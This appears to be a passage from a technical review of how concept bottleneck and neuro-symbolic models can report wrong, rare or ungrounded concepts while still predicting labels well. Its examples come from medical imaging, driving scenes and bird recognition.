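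Correcting the nose shape could make the predicted label worse. If a user changes it from an extended V to a shallow U, with scores of exactly 1 and 0, the logit for "no pain" falls by 1.6 relative to "moderate pain", based on weights averaged over the five folds. This divides the odds of "no pain" against "moderate pain" by about five. The model's confidence in its label was only 37% to 47% in three published examples, so a change of that size could easily turn a right label into a wrong one.

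The team blames the lack of examples, which explains why the model cannot recognise an extended V but not why it reports one so often. With one positive example in 332, a detector would normally learn never to report the state. Joint training may have pushed the nose score towards whatever helped predict pain, but at λ = 1 the concept loss should have discouraged such frequent errors. The paper is also inconsistent about the scale, calling the shallow U the most severe nose state in one passage and giving it level 0 in its tables, so it is worth checking whether the nose labels were mixed up in the code.

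Removing the exchange of information between regions raised concept accuracy from 80.1% to 91.1%, and using three exchanges raised it to 91.3%. Both versions may score higher simply because they stopped classifying noses as tense. If the full model's nose detector had always output "shallow U", with no change to the ears and eyes, pooled accuracy would have been 91.0%. The team's explanation for the first gain is that the exchange makes each region's score depend partly on the rest of the face. That doesn't explain why accuracy also rose with three exchanges, which should increase this dependence. Recall for each state would show whether the two versions still detect tense noses.

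### What 24 severe cases can support

Even the better results come from small samples. The model found 11 of 34 flipped ears, so the 95% confidence interval for recall is roughly 19% to 49%. The real uncertainty is larger, because this calculation assumes the ears are independent, and two ears on the same sheep are not. For partly closed eyes, the 95% interval for recall is about 49% to 68%.

The dataset has 24 photographs of severe pain, so each test fold has about five. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán report that the model does not reliably recognise this class and draw no conclusions about it. One reason may be that the label predictor gives a flipped ear little weight. A flipped ear makes a photograph severe by definition, but changing an ear from flat to flipped raises the logit for "severe" relative to "no pain" by only 0.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. The model can therefore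 detect a flipped ear correctly and still predict the wrong label.

The study also supplied the location of every facial region, which a farm system would have to detect. It did not test whether the explanations help people who look after sheep.

### Rare findings in chest x-rays and health records

Larger clinical datasets show a similar gap between accuracy and detection. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, used 40,083 x-rays and took the labels for 11 concepts from radiologists' written reports. These are the four concepts with the highest accuracy:

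| Concept | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular hilum or mediastinum (the centre of the chest) | 90.1% | 0.730 |
| Enlarged heart | 87.5% | 0.865 |
| Unremarkable | 86.3% | 0.907 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | 85.0% | 0.725 |
| Mean of all 11 concepts | 81.4% | 0.801 |

The detector has high accuracy on consolidation and on irregular hilum or mediastinum, but its AUCs for these two concepts are the lowest of the 11. Rafferty and colleagues describe both as rarer and say that the detector scores lower on rarer concepts. For these two, that is true of AUC but not of accuracy. If an irregular hilum or mediastinum appears in fewer than 9.9% of the x-rays, a detector that never reports it would be more accurate than theirs.

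The same study illustrates that a diagnosis score can be a poor measure of concept accuracy. Three label predictors received identical concept predictions from the same detector, but their mean AUC over six diagnostic labels ranged from 0.736 to 0.797.

*Automatically pre-screening patients for the rare disease aromatic l-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency* describes a system that looks for signs of this inherited disorder in health records. It tests the system's concept recognisers on 291 patients and gives the number of positive cases for each concept. Average precision estimates the area under the precision-recall curve, so its chance level is roughly the concept's prevalence. The last column, calculated from the published figures, places each recogniser on a scale from chance (0%) to a perfect ranking (100%).

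| Concept | Positive patients | Prevalence | Average precision | Average precision ÷ prevalence | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 24 | 8.2% | 0.11 | 1.3 | 3% |
| Autonomic dysfunction | 34 | 11.7% | 0.20 | 1.7 | 9% |
| Low muscle tone | 54 | 18.6% | 0.68 | 3.7 | 61% |
| Cerebral palsy | 67 | 23.0% | 0.95 | 4.1 | 93% |
| Feeding problems | 105 | 36.1% | 0.84 | 2.3 | 75% |
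| Developmental delay | 157 | 54.0% | 0.94 | 1.7 | 87% |
| Epilepsy or seizures | 205 | 70.4% | 0.99 | 1.4 | 96% |

Predictions of the two rarest of these concepts are barely better than chance, even after allowing for prevalence. Cerebral palsy is an exception to the pattern, perhaps because doctors usually record it by name, while they can describe poor sleep in many ways.

The study reports "lift", which is average precision divided by prevalence. Unlike the sheep study's ratio, lift takes false alarms into account, but it cannot exceed 1 divided by the prevalence. The lift of 1.4 for epilepsy is therefore almost the highest possible, while the 1.3 for insomnia is only slightly better than the 1 expected from a random ranking and far below the 12 that a perfect ranking would score.

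### Weak concepts that are not simply rare

Many clinical papers report only an average over concepts. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary CBM had a mean AUC of 0.741 over 16 signs and a diagnostic AUC of 0.869.

A poorly predicted concept can go unnoticed in such an average. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) reports separate results for five concepts in a different breast ultrasound model, tested on 807 lesions. Four had AUCs between 0.84 and 0.92, but the fifth, posterior features (changes in the image behind a lesion), had an AUC of only 0.616. The model's AUC for cancer was still 0.863.

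Two radiologists who described the same lesions agreed less on posterior features (κ = 0.309) than on the other concepts (κ = 0.568 to 0.730). The detector may therefore have done badly on posterior features because the radiologist who labelled its training images was applying an ambiguous term, rather than because one value was rare. However, kappa also tends to fall when one value is rare, so the low agreement does not rule out imbalance.

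Bunnell and colleagues also corrected wrong concept predictions. Moving each wrong score just past the threshold, to a probability of 0.51 for the correct value, raised the cancer AUC from 0.863 to 0.885. Moving it to 0.99 instead lowered the AUC to 0.839. The team suggests the AUC fell because the label predictor had trained on less extreme scores.

### When concept errors do reach the diagnosis

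Poor concept predictions can lead to a wrong final label. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2025) compares a concept detector trained on full concept labels with one trained without concept labels for each image, using only how often each concept occurs in each class.

| Dataset | Concept F1, full labels | Concept F1, class frequencies | Label F1, full labels | Label F1, class frequencies |
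|---|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells (10,198 images) | 88.8% | 79.0% | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| Skin lesions (200 images) | 75.4% | 69.0% | 77.1% | 45.2% |

On the blood cells, concept F1 fell by about ten points, but label F1 fell by only one. On the skin lesions, a smaller drop in concept F1 came with a 32-point drop in label F1. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues attribute this to the small dataset and to errors on two signs of melanoma, atypical pigment network (F1 of 61%) and irregular dots and globules (F1 of 48%). Average concept F1 gave little indication of the drop in label F1 because the errors were in concepts that the diagnosis depended on. The choice of label predictor also affected label F1. With the same method of learning concepts, a predictor that uses the most informative concepts one at a time and can bypass unreliable ones reached 87.5%.

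### Skin diseases with too many rare signs

Some clinical vocabularies have so many rare concepts that researchers leave out most of the vocabulary. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,230 images of skin disease that dermatologists labelled for 48 concepts. The paper's bottleneck model uses only the 22 concepts that appear in at least 50 images, and leaves out the other 26, which each appear in fewer than 1.6% of the images. Even without those 26 concepts, the bottleneck model was better at telling malignant from benign lesions on a separate set of images than the black-box model it was built from, with an AUC of 0.639 compared with 0.595.

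*DermKG* (Huang, Li and Lin, 2026) reports that SkinCon images show an average of 3.11 of the 48 concepts. A detector that always predicted "absent" would therefore have a pooled concept accuracy of 93.5%.

Huang and colleagues gave their label predictors the dermatologists' own concept labels, so errors in concept detection could not affect the results. Many diseases share the same description, so even the best possible predictor could name the right one of 113 diseases in only 38.9% of images. For nine broad categories of disease, the limit was 77.6%. Low task accuracy on this dataset is therefore not evidence that a model detects the concepts badly.

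Class imbalance led to poor predictions for rare categories even when the concepts were correct. Inflammatory conditions make up 65% of the images, and the strongest standard label predictor reached 67.4% accuracy across the nine categories mostly by predicting that category. Its average recall on the other eight was 17%. A model that Huang and colleagues designed to give rare categories more weight raised that recall to 39%, but its accuracy fell to 51.9% because it identified fewer inflammatory conditions.

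## Wrong concepts that always give the right label

In a reasoning shortcut, a model makes systematic mistakes about concepts but still predicts the right label for every input in the data. This is the opposite of the skin-disease experiments, where correct concepts often led to the wrong label.

Most research on shortcuts concerns neuro-symbolic models. Like a CBM, such a model detects concepts with a neural network, but it computes the label with a fixed, human-written rule, such as a traffic law, instead of a learned label predictor. Developers usually train it on final labels alone to avoid labelling concepts, and hope the rule will force the network to learn the right ones.

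DeepProbLog, one of the most studied systems of this kind, computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it:

```
P(label | image)  =  sum of P(combination | image)
                     over all combinations that lead to that label
```

Training raises this sum for the correct label. Any combination of concepts that leads to that label can increase the sum, whether or not it describes the image.

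### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, illustrate the problem with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. These two concepts allow four kinds of scene:

| True scene | Correct action | Predicted combinations that give this action |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | 1 |
| Red light only | Stop | 3 |
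| Pedestrian only | Stop | 3 |
| Both | Stop | 3 |

A deterministic map assigns one predicted combination to each kind of scene. There are 4^4 = 256 such maps, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 of them always give the right action. One of the 27 is the intended map, which predicts the correct combination for every scene, and the other 26 are shortcuts. For example, one shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights, and another predicts both whenever the car has to stop.

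A third shortcut reports a red light and no pedestrian whenever the car has to stop. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 scenes have a red light and 100 have a pedestrian, including 30 that have both. The model then misses all 100 pedestrians and reports 70 red lights that are not there:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 100% |
| Pooled concept accuracy | 99.15% |
| Red-light recall | 100% |
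| Red-light precision | 97.7% |
| Pedestrian accuracy | 99% |
| Pedestrian recall | 0% |

The false red lights make every label correct, so training has no label error to reduce. If the model missed the pedestrians but reported red lights correctly, the car would drive on in 70 scenes and task accuracy would be 99.3%. That drop in accuracy is small, as the prevalence bound implies, but it would give training an error to correct.

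Marconato and colleagues then imagine the same concept detector in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Because the detector never reports a pedestrian, the ambulance would drive on in all 100 scenes that have one. Task accuracy under the new rule would still be 99%, because the other 9,900 scenes have no pedestrian.

The shortcut can also mislead users of the ordinary car. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation cites a red light. If a user deletes the false red light without adding the pedestrian, the rule changes the action to "go".

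Unlike leakage, a shortcut can occur without hidden information in the scores. In the cat-and-dog example, the label depended on small differences between scores that rounding would remove. In the driving example, the shortcut works even when every score is exactly 0 or 1, so using a hard CBM does not prevent shortcuts.

### Why labels cannot identify the concepts

Let g be the true combination of concepts, α the map from true to predicted combinations, and β the rule. Following the definition that Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give in their overview of the field, a deterministic map α is a reasoning shortcut if

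```
α(g) ≠ g           for at least one combination g, and
β(α(g)) = β(g)     for every combination g in the data
```

If every combination occurs in the data and the detector can learn any map, the number of maps that always give the right label is the product of M^M over all labels, where M is the number of combinations that lead to that label. For the car, that is 1^1 × 3^3 = 27. Adding concepts increases this number quickly. If the car also needs a green light to go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop", and 7^7 = 823,543 maps give the right action.

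All of these maps fit the training labels equally well, so adding more scenes of the same kinds cannot single out the intended one. In statistical terms, the concepts are not identifiable from the labels, even with unlimited data, if two combinations of concepts lead to the same label and the detector is flexible enough to confuse them.

Perfect labels guarantee perfect concepts if every combination of concepts leads to a different label, as with the rule "twice the first concept plus the second". But few practical tasks have such a rule. One driving dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts and four yes-or-no actions, which makes over two million possible combinations of concepts but only 16 of actions.

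Checking that swapping any two concepts would change at least one label is not enough to rule out wrong concepts that always give the right label. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) gives a set of rules that passes this test, yet the concepts can still change places in a cycle of three or more without affecting any label.

Counting maps does not show how likely training is to reach each one. DeepProbLog's arithmetic suggests that errors like the false red light can reinforce themselves. If the detector scores pedestrians and red lights independently, as p and r, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). Training on a scene labelled "stop" then pushes up the two logits in the ratio p : r, so with a pedestrian score of 0.2 and a red-light score of 0.6, it pushes the red-light logit three times as hard. If a network has learned to recognise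 common red lights and gives a rare pedestrian scene a slightly raised red-light score, training can increase that score until the network confidently detects a red light that is not there.

CBMs can fail in even more ways because they also learn the label predictor. Without concept labels, they can learn wrong concepts together with a wrong rule, which the 2026 overview calls a joint reasoning shortcut. The sheep model trained without concept labels may be an example.

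If every training image has concept labels, a shortcut no longer minimises the training loss, but the penalty for using it may be small when the concept is rare. The false-red-light shortcut gets only 170 of 20,000 concept predictions wrong, and a small λ in joint training reduces the penalty further.

### Four factors and their remedies

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues identify four factors that determine how many shortcuts exist: the rule, the concept combinations in the data, the training objective and the architecture of the detector. Changing any of them can rule out some shortcuts. The table below shows how several changes affect the driving example, using the same 10,000 scenes. The last column gives the pedestrian recall of the worst remaining map.

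| Change | Maps left | Lowest pedestrian recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 0% |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a red light | 9 | 0% |
| Concept labels for scenes with only a pedestrian | 9 | 70% |
| Different predicted combinations for different kinds of scene | 6 | 30% |
| Training on the car's and the ambulance's rules together | 4 | 100% |
| Each concept score depends only on its own object | 1 | 100% |

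Concept labels rule out shortcuts by changing the training objective. Labelling the scenes with only a red light removes two-thirds of the maps, but not the one that misses every pedestrian. Labelling the much rarer scenes with only a pedestrian removes just as many maps and guarantees a recall of at least 70%. The number of shortcuts left is therefore a poor guide to how safe a rare concept is.

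Adding a reconstruction loss requires the network to rebuild the image from the concepts and some additional information about style, which makes it less likely to give different kinds of scene the same combination of concepts. It cannot stop the network from swapping two concepts, since swapped concepts still distinguish the scenes. It may also do little for rare concepts, because failing to rebuild an occasional pedestrian adds little to the average loss.

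Adding the ambulance's rule works better because its labels depend directly on pedestrians. But someone has to find a second task that separates the confused concepts and collect labels for it.

The last row of the table requires an architecture that analyses each object separately. This is easy for two handwritten digits side by side, but in a street scene the model first has to locate the pedestrians and traffic lights.

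Gaps in the training data increase the number of maps that give the right training labels. If no training scene has both a pedestrian and a red light, the detector can report anything for that combination, and the number of these maps rises from 27 to 36.

The rule can also make a concept hard to learn even if the concept is common in the data. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' 2026 overview, a model learns to recognise digits from pairs labelled only with the larger digit. If all ten digits are equally common, 19% of pairs have the label 9 and only 1% have the label 0. Only the label 0 determines both digits, so the most direct evidence of what a zero looks like is rare.

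### How often trained models learn shortcuts

The 2023 paper tested three neuro-symbolic systems on adding two handwritten digits: DeepProbLog; Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic; and the semantic loss, which penalises predictions that break the rule. The training data included every pair of digits. Depending on the system, 83% to 100% of the runs with near-perfect label predictions had learned a shortcut. No such run had learned one when the network processed each digit separately.

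Processing the two digits separately did not prevent wrong digit labels when the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each made up of two even or two odd digits. F1 for the sums was 98.1% with Logic Tensor Networks and 99.3% with the semantic loss, but F1 for the digits was below 0.5% with both. Random guesses would be right about one time in ten, so the models must have learned consistent but wrong labels for the digits.

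No single remedy worked reliably on this task. Combining concept labels with an entropy penalty raised digit F1 to 98.6% with Logic Tensor Networks and 88.0% with DeepProbLog, but only to 41.5% with the semantic loss. The entropy penalty pushes the model to use all values of a concept equally often, which suits digits but not rare concepts. If pedestrians appeared in 1% of scenes, for example, the penalty would push the model towards predicting them in half of all scenes.

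In an experiment with only a few digit pairs, all three systems reached a digit F1 of at least 98.3% when trained on sums and products together. When trained on products alone, the system using the semantic loss reached 76.1% and Logic Tensor Networks reached 78.1%, but each misclassified every example of one digit.

### Results on driving scenes

BDD-OIA is a set of dashcam images with labels for 21 concepts, such as red lights and obstacles, and four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In their 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on it with and without concept labels. The results are averages over ten runs, and each F1 score is a mean over either the four actions or the 21 concepts.

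| Training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action labels and entropy penalty | 72.1% | 48.1% |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Action and concept labels, entropy penalty | 68.3% | 61.7% |

Concept labels raised concept F1 by 21 percentage points but lowered action F1 by three. A developer who compared only action F1 would have chosen the model without concept labels, even though its concepts were much worse.

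Shortcuts don't explain all the concept errors, since concept F1 was only about 60% even with concept labels. Some concepts may be hard to detect, and some labels were poor. In many images, annotators had marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent, so every version of the model learned to predict that they were absent.

These averages do not reveal whether the model detected pedestrians in particular.

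Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues created rsbench, a collection of tasks for studying shortcuts, in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024). One task, SDD-OIA, uses computer-generated traffic scenes with the same concepts and actions as BDD-OIA. The team also tested each model in a scenario where an ambulance may cross red lights in an emergency.

| Model | Action F1 | Concept F1 | Action F1, ambulance |
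|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| CBM | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Black box | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Black box using CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

The black-box model had the best action F1 on the ordinary rules, but its score fell by almost half in the ambulance scenario. The CBM had the best concept F1, partly because it was the only model trained with concept labels. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the CBM's low action F1 to its linear label predictor, which was too simple for the traffic rules.

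Every model did worse in the ambulance scenario, as expected if they had learned shortcuts. But concept F1 did not predict which model would do best. The model using CLIP, an image-and-text network trained on many captioned pictures, had the lowest concept F1 and the highest score in the scenario. One explanation is that the new rule depends on only a few of the concepts, so errors on the others don't lower the score. Another is that the concept scores for the two black boxes are too low, because the team had to infer their concepts from internal activations. The team warns that this method can misjudge what a network has learned.

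### Do a few concept labels cover rare concepts?

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but labelling a random sample can miss a rare concept. If pedestrians appear in 1% of scenes, a random sample of 100 scenes has a 37% chance of containing none. A sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

Models may learn little about unlabelled concepts. In a digit-addition task from rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues gave a CBM 100 concept labels, covering only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Its mean F1 over all ten digits was 0.44. A model that recognised those four digits perfectly and never recognised the other six would score 0.40, so the labels may have helped little with them.

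Choosing examples by concept avoids this problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) describes a method that can work with one labelled example per concept, even for rare concepts. The method averages the network's internal representations of each concept's labelled examples into a prototype, then scores new inputs by their distance from each prototype. With one example per concept, it raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4% to 96% on a digit-addition task and from 25% to 94% on a task with coloured shapes.

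One example may be enough for a digit because different people's sevens look much alike. Pedestrians vary more in size, posture and clothing, and parked cars can partly hide them, so a single example may represent them poorly. The paper also reports better concepts on BDD-OIA. But according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, none of the four remedies tested on that dataset, including prototypes and ordinary concept labels, eliminates every shortcut.

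Labelling every concept at least once can also leave some combinations of concepts unlabelled. A flexible detector may recognise pedestrians correctly when there is no red light but miss them when there is one. In the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires labelled examples of every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have over two million combinations. Processing each object separately reduces this number, because what the detector learns about pedestrians in one scene then applies to others.

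Another approach is to find the scenes where labels would help most. A method called bears trains several concept detectors, typically five to ten, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. On a scene with only a pedestrian, one may detect a pedestrian and another a red light. This disagreement marks the scene as worth labelling, even though every detector leads to the right action. The 2026 overview reports that choosing scenes to label this way works better than using the uncertainty of a single DeepProbLog model, which often assigns high probability to wrong concepts.

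This could especially help with rare concepts, because the detectors can disagree about a pedestrian even if pedestrians appear in only 1% of scenes. A developer would have to look for disagreement scene by scene, since an average over all scenes would hide it. The method also fails if all the detectors learn the same shortcut, such as reporting a red light whenever there is a pedestrian, because they then agree and give no sign that the scene needs a label.

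## High concept accuracy without visual evidence in bird recognition

The driving model's false report of a red light does not match the concept labels, so checking it against them reveals the error. In bird recognition, a model can match every concept label without using any evidence of the concept in the photograph. A concept score is grounded if it depends on the evidence a person would use to recognise the concept, such as the legs for "orange legs". Concept accuracy can reveal a lack of grounding only if the labels describe what each photograph shows, and the bird labels most researchers use do not.

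### From 312 attributes to 112

For each photograph in the bird dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), one crowdworker who was not a bird expert marked 312 attributes as present or absent. The worker also rated each answer from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The dataset also gives the positions of 15 body parts.

Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy. Some workers might call a belly red and others rufous, a reddish brown. The team therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. The team then dropped every attribute that fewer than 10 of the 200 species had after the vote, which left 112 attributes.

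Both steps remove rare concepts. Suppose only the males of a species have a red crown, and 40% of its photographs show one. After the vote, all of its photographs have the label "no red crown". If this happens in 30 species and the majority label is "red crown" in fewer than ten others, the attribute disappears from the dataset, even though a red crown is visible in about 700 photographs.

The vote also adds attributes that a photograph does not show. A swimming duck is labelled with its species' leg colour even if its legs are under water. Koh and colleagues acknowledged such exceptions but considered the labels mostly right. In their intervention tests, however, they marked the attributes of any hidden part as "absent". They still called the results optimistic, because the tests assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike.

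### How a species classifier can score perfectly on concepts

With class-level labels, a detector could recognise the species from any cue, such as the shape of the head, and output that species' list of attributes. If a is the share of species it gets right, and d is the average share of attributes on which the true species and the mistaken one differ, then

```
concept accuracy = 1 − (1 − a) × d
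```

A detector that looks up attributes by species would have a concept accuracy of 100% if it always recognised the species. With the species accuracy of Koh and colleagues' joint model, it would match that model's concept error of 3.1% if the species it confused differed on about 17 attributes. The joint model's concept accuracy therefore does not show whether the model worked by lookup.

Checking the concepts one by one would not help either. A perfect lookup would have perfect recall, precision and AUC on every attribute, even the rare ones, because the test labels come from the same species lists.

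### Comparing the labels with individual photographs

Saralajew and colleagues compared the dataset's class-level labels with the workers' original labels for the same 112 attributes. The two agreed on about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Keeping only the 55% of pairs with the highest certainty rating raised agreement to just 84%.

A detector that reproduced the workers' labels exactly would therefore have a concept accuracy of about 82% against the class-level labels, while standard bird models reach about 95%. The team concludes that scores far above 82% require predicting attributes that are not visible. This is probably true of many predictions, but some of the disagreement between the two sets of labels comes from workers' mistakes. If a worker overlooks an orange beak, a detector that finds it will match the class-level label based on visible evidence. Filtering by certainty does not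 remove all such mistakes, because workers can be wrong even when they are certain.

In about 64% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present but the class-level label was "absent". Hidden body parts cause the opposite disagreement, so they explain a minority of cases. Differences within species and workers' mistakes probably explain most of the rest.

The team also measured how well the workers' labels alone predict the species. The best of three kinds of classifier, a small neural network, reached 37.5% accuracy, compared with 0.5% by chance. Standard CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%, so they must use information in the photographs that is missing from these labels.

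Saralajew and colleagues treat 37% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than a ceiling. The labels are noisy, and a photograph can show how curved a beak is, while the label records only whether it is curved. The classifiers also had only about 24 training examples per species, which probably lowered their accuracy.

Testing a model on the per-image labels does not necessarily reveal whether it is only recognising the species and looking up that species' concepts. A perfect lookup reproduces the class-level labels, so it would agree with about 82% of the per-image labels. A CBM trained on the per-image labels scored slightly lower on them, at 80.2%, and one trained on class-level labels scored 81.1%. The team takes such results as evidence that the two sets of labels are broadly consistent, but a model that recognised only species would score almost the same.

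### Predicting the species from concept scores

To locate the extra species information, the team trained models on each set of labels and fitted linear probes to predict the species from the concept scores alone. The table also includes a "constrained" model, described below, which makes no species prediction of its own.

| Training and test labels | Model | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species, model | Species, probe | Species, probe on hard scores |
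|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-level | CEM | 94.9% | 0.902 | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Class-level | CBM | 94.8% | 0.894 | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Class-level | Constrained | 90.4% | 0.832 | – | 42.8% | 46.0% |
| Per-image | CEM | 79.8% | 0.666 | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| Per-image | CBM | 80.2% | 0.640 | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Per-image | Constrained | 74.8% | 0.702 | – | 25.2% | 21.8% |

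The CEM predicts species more accurately than the probe, by 7 points with class-level labels and 15 with per-image labels. Its label predictor takes a vector for each concept as input, and a second probe on those vectors either matches the CEM's accuracy to within two points or exceeds it. The information the first probe lacks is therefore in the vectors, which the user does not see.

The CBM's gap of 1 to 4 points is harder to interpret. Its label predictor receives only the concepts as input, so the gap probably comes from differences in how the team trained the predictor and the probe. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

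With class-level labels, converting the scores to hard yes-or-no values lowers the species accuracy of the CBM and CEM by less than one point, because 112 such values are more than enough to identify a species. The CEM's hard predictions differ from the nearest species list by only 3.9 attributes on average. The workers' labels differ from the list for the bird's own species by about 20, although another species' list may sometimes be closer. So the CEM's concept predictions resemble a species list much more than they resemble a worker's description of a photograph.

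### Two measures that rank the models differently

With per-image labels, the standard CBM has higher concept accuracy than the constrained model (80.2% vs. 74.8%) but lower AUC (0.640 vs. 0.702). With class-level labels, the standard CBM is better on both measures.

Class imbalance can cause such a reversal, as it did for the two cyst detectors. Suppose an attribute is present in 20% of photographs, and two detectors give hard scores:

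| Detector | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom fires | 30% | 93% | 80.4% | 0.615 | 52% |
| Often fires | 60% | 79% | 75.2% | 0.695 | 42% |

These invented detectors roughly reproduce the published pattern. The detector that often fires finds twice as many occurrences but is less accurate than always predicting "absent".

The constrained model's training may also have contributed to the reversal. With per-image labels, the team weighted each concept label between 0.1 and 1 according to the worker's certainty. If workers mostly marked the attributes of hidden parts as absent, this weighting reduced the influence of many negative examples and so raised the model's concept scores, much as extra weight on positive examples does. Higher scores can lower accuracy without changing AUC. Recall and precision for each attribute would help distinguish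 these explanations.

Neither model is good at detecting attributes in individual photographs, since both AUCs are closer to chance than to 1.

### Limiting how much of the bird the model can use

In an ordinary image network, a score for "red wing" can depend on almost any part of the photograph. The constrained model instead uses BagNet-33, a network whose features each depend on a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. Each concept has its own set of features, and its score is the best match in any patch. The model trains only on concept labels.

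To isolate the effect of patch size, the team compared this model with versions that used smaller patches or an ordinary ResNet50 network. They also tried joint training. All these versions used class-level labels. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the concept scores.

| Network | Training | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Concepts only | 95.8% | 0.929 | 72.1% |
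| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Concepts only | 90.4% | 0.832 | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | Concepts only | 84.0% | 0.800 | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | Concepts only | 76.2% | 0.740 | 15.9% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Joint | 70.6% | 0.724 | 55.0% |

Replacing ResNet50 with a network limited to 33-pixel patches reduced the probe's accuracy from 72% to 43%. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores comes from outside a local patch. But concept accuracy fell too, and less accurate concept predictions can by themselves make species harder to predict, as in Park and colleagues' experiments with label noise. A small patch can also miss real evidence, such as the pattern of a whole wing.

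The team warns that changing the network may change more than the patch size. They also did not test every combination of design choices, so they present the results as evidence of a mechanism rather than an exact breakdown of causes.

They note that 43% is close to the 37% reference, but the same model reached only 25% with per-image labels, and they count that as within the band too. A band this wide cannot show precisely when a model's scores stop containing information from outside the concepts.

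Joint training raised the probe's accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. This drop may be smaller in other models, since the standard CBM in the audit also used joint training and had a concept accuracy of 94.8%.

A separate experiment produced an even larger gap between concept accuracy and species accuracy. A standard concept score depends on both the direction and the length of the network's feature vector. When the team fixed the lengths of the feature and concept vectors in a CBM, concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They infer that vector length carries species information. Fixing the lengths also confines the scores to a narrow range, which may have made the species harder to learn.

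### Tail colours predicted from the head

Small patches make it possible to trace each score to its evidence. In the constrained model, the patch with the best match determines the whole score. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept:

| Body part | Trained on class-level labels | Trained on per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
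| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |

A random point in the image would fall that close to a given part at most about 7% of the time. The test included only photographs in which the part was visible and the model correctly predicted the concept. With class-level labels, the model could therefore predict tail attributes correctly even though its evidence was almost never near the tail. It mostly used the head, which is highly distinctive of a species. Restricting the model to small patches did not ground its concepts, because with class-level labels it can predict a concept from any patch that identifies the species.

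Per-image labels reduced the bias towards the head, but the model still had trouble with legs and tails. It also had trouble with concepts that share a description, such as a white throat and a white belly. The best patch was closer to the correct part than to the other part in 56.9% of cases with per-image labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%.

The team then blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score fell. For comparison, they also blurred unrelated parts and random areas. In the table, the drops for unrelated parts and random areas are calculated from published differences. The last column refers to blurring the relevant part.

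| Model | Score range | Drop, relevant part | Drop, unrelated part | Drop, random area | Species prediction changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | −1 to 1 | 0.437 | 0.284 | 0.082 | 29.1% |
| CEM | 0 to 1 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 19.4% |

The two models use different score ranges, networks and image cropping, so their rows are not directly comparable. Blurring the relevant part hardly affected the CEM's concept scores but changed the predicted species in nearly one case in five. A user who looked only at the scores would see almost no reason for the change.

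Part of this insensitivity may come from the probability scale. When a probability is close to 1, a large change in evidence can have little effect on it. For example, a fall in the logit from 6 to 4 lowers the probability by less than 0.02. Measuring logits would show whether this happened.

The constrained model responded more strongly, but mostly to the head. Blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.755 for head concepts and 0.135 for the others.

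Poor grounding can also undermine interventions, though the team did not test any. If a "tail colour" score depends on the head, the label predictor will have learned to use it as evidence from the head. When a user corrects the score by looking at the tail, the new value means something different from the scores the label predictor learned from.

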